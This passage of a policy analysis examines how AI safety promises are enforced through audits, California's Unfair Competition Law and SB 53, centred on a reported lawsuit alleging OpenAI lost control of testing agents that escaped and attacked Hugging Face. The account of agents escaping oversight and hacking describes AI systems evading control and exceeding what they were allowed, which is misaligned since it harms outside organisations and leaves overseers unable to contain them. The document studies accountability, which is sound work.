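External auditing is promising, but its value depends on the auditor's instructions, access to logs and staff, and whether the public or the federal overseer sees the findings. Without a legal duty to be audited, a company that dislikes the findings can change the auditor or leave the Accord.

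### When a false promise breaks consumer law

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company misleads people about it. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the state generally has to show that the statement was likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer relied on the statement.

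A lawsuit over a company's public promises involves much of the same work as an audit. Someone has to establish what the company said, what an ordinary reader would have understood by it, and what staff were doing at the time. Vague promises make both harder. Still, the New Mexico verdict against Meta shows that a state can win such a case before a jury.

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that the company instead removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or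 missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is separate from his allegation that its conduct didn't match its public statements. If both allegations are true, OpenAI had internal guidance that might have prevented some of the harm, but staff didn't follow it. A reviewer who only compared the internal policies with the public statements might have found that they agreed.

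The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI says it is being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* adds that OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and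 promised more isolated test environments. The deception claim concerns what OpenAI told people about its own testing, so the point about other labs doesn't answer it, though that point has some force as a complaint about fairness.

The two claims are under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community and doesn't depend on any promise. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, and the complaint's title page doesn't cite it. SB 53 could still support the first claim, because the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on violations of other statutes.

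Bonta may have practical reasons for this choice. SB 53 provides for penalties, while the older laws also let him ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from misconduct. They also cover statements that never appeared in a safety framework. Penalties under the older laws are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to match the maximum for a single breach of SB 53.

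The case also shows how hard it is to get internal records, even with legal powers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of its cooperation. A court may have to decide what OpenAI must hand over. An auditor with a contractual or statutory right to the incident log could have asked for it before the attack.

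OpenAI has since made another promise that auditors could test. According to Reuters, it published a framework on September 16 for disclosing such incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". An auditor could compare OpenAI's internal log of incidents since that date with its disclosures, and ask who decided to withhold any undisclosed incidents and why.

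The Florida Attorney General has brought a similar claim about a consumer product, alleging that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

### Would anyone notice a broken promise?

To see which rules check conduct, suppose a developer promises in its framework that a safety committee will review the test results before every release. It then releases a model on a Monday, but the committee doesn't meet until Thursday. The minutes record a unanimous approval, and nobody outside the company has read them.

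| Rule | Does the early release break it? | Who would look? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, because the developer didn't comply with its framework | The attorney general, probably after a tip |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably, because the developer didn't implement its framework | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| California's AB 1405 | No, but a registered auditor should report it | Only an auditor that the developer chose to hire |
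| EU code of practice | Yes, for a company that signed | The developer itself, every year, and the AI Office if it asks |
| White House Accord | Not in a way that a court could enforce | The external auditor, if the instructions cover it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Only if a public statement about the review was likely to mislead | The attorney general, after an investigation |

SB 53 therefore requires more than a written policy, but it provides no regular way to check whether the company follows it. A regulator who read only the published framework and the transparency report would have no reason to suspect anything. A member of the safety committee who reported the early release would have legal protection, but the American fraud data give little reason to think that such protection alone makes employees more willing to speak up.

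The Illinois audit is the best chance of catching such a breach without a whistleblower, and the check shouldn't be difficult. A developer might release only a dozen models in a year, so the auditor could check every release rather than a sample. They could ask for the committee's minutes and compare them with the public release dates.
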